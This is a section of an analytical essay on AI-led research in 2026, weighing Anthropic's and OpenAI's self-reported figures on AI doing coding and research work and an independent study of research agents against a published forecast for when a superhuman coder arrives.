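### AI-led research in 2026

Most evidence on the remaining gaps comes from AI developers, who are reporting on themselves and have an interest in impressive numbers. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share.

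If these figures are roughly right, Claude already works in large codebases and on the company's own projects, two of the later gaps on the list. It began doing so before anyone had shown that a model could reliably complete month-long projects. Developers seem to be closing several gaps at once, so adding up the estimates probably overstates the total.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and set the priorities. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful four- to eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention.

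Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) offer an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

Two papers are a very small sample, but how the agents fell short is informative. A superhuman coder only has to carry out experiments, so the rejections don't count directly against the forecast. But Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research judgement of a typical researcher at a leading company. If agents become skilled engineers well before they develop that judgement, companies could reach the forecast's target and see their research speed up by much less than the 8.5 times Lifland assumed.

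Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed that when RE-Bench was saturated, agents would need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks but could sometimes work for hours almost alone. That is close to what OpenAI reported in September 2026. If the time needed to close the remaining gaps is counted from then, Lifland's original medians and the corrected formula give a superhuman coder 28 months later, around the start of 2029. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, which would also need the judgement that the agents lacked, is March 2028.
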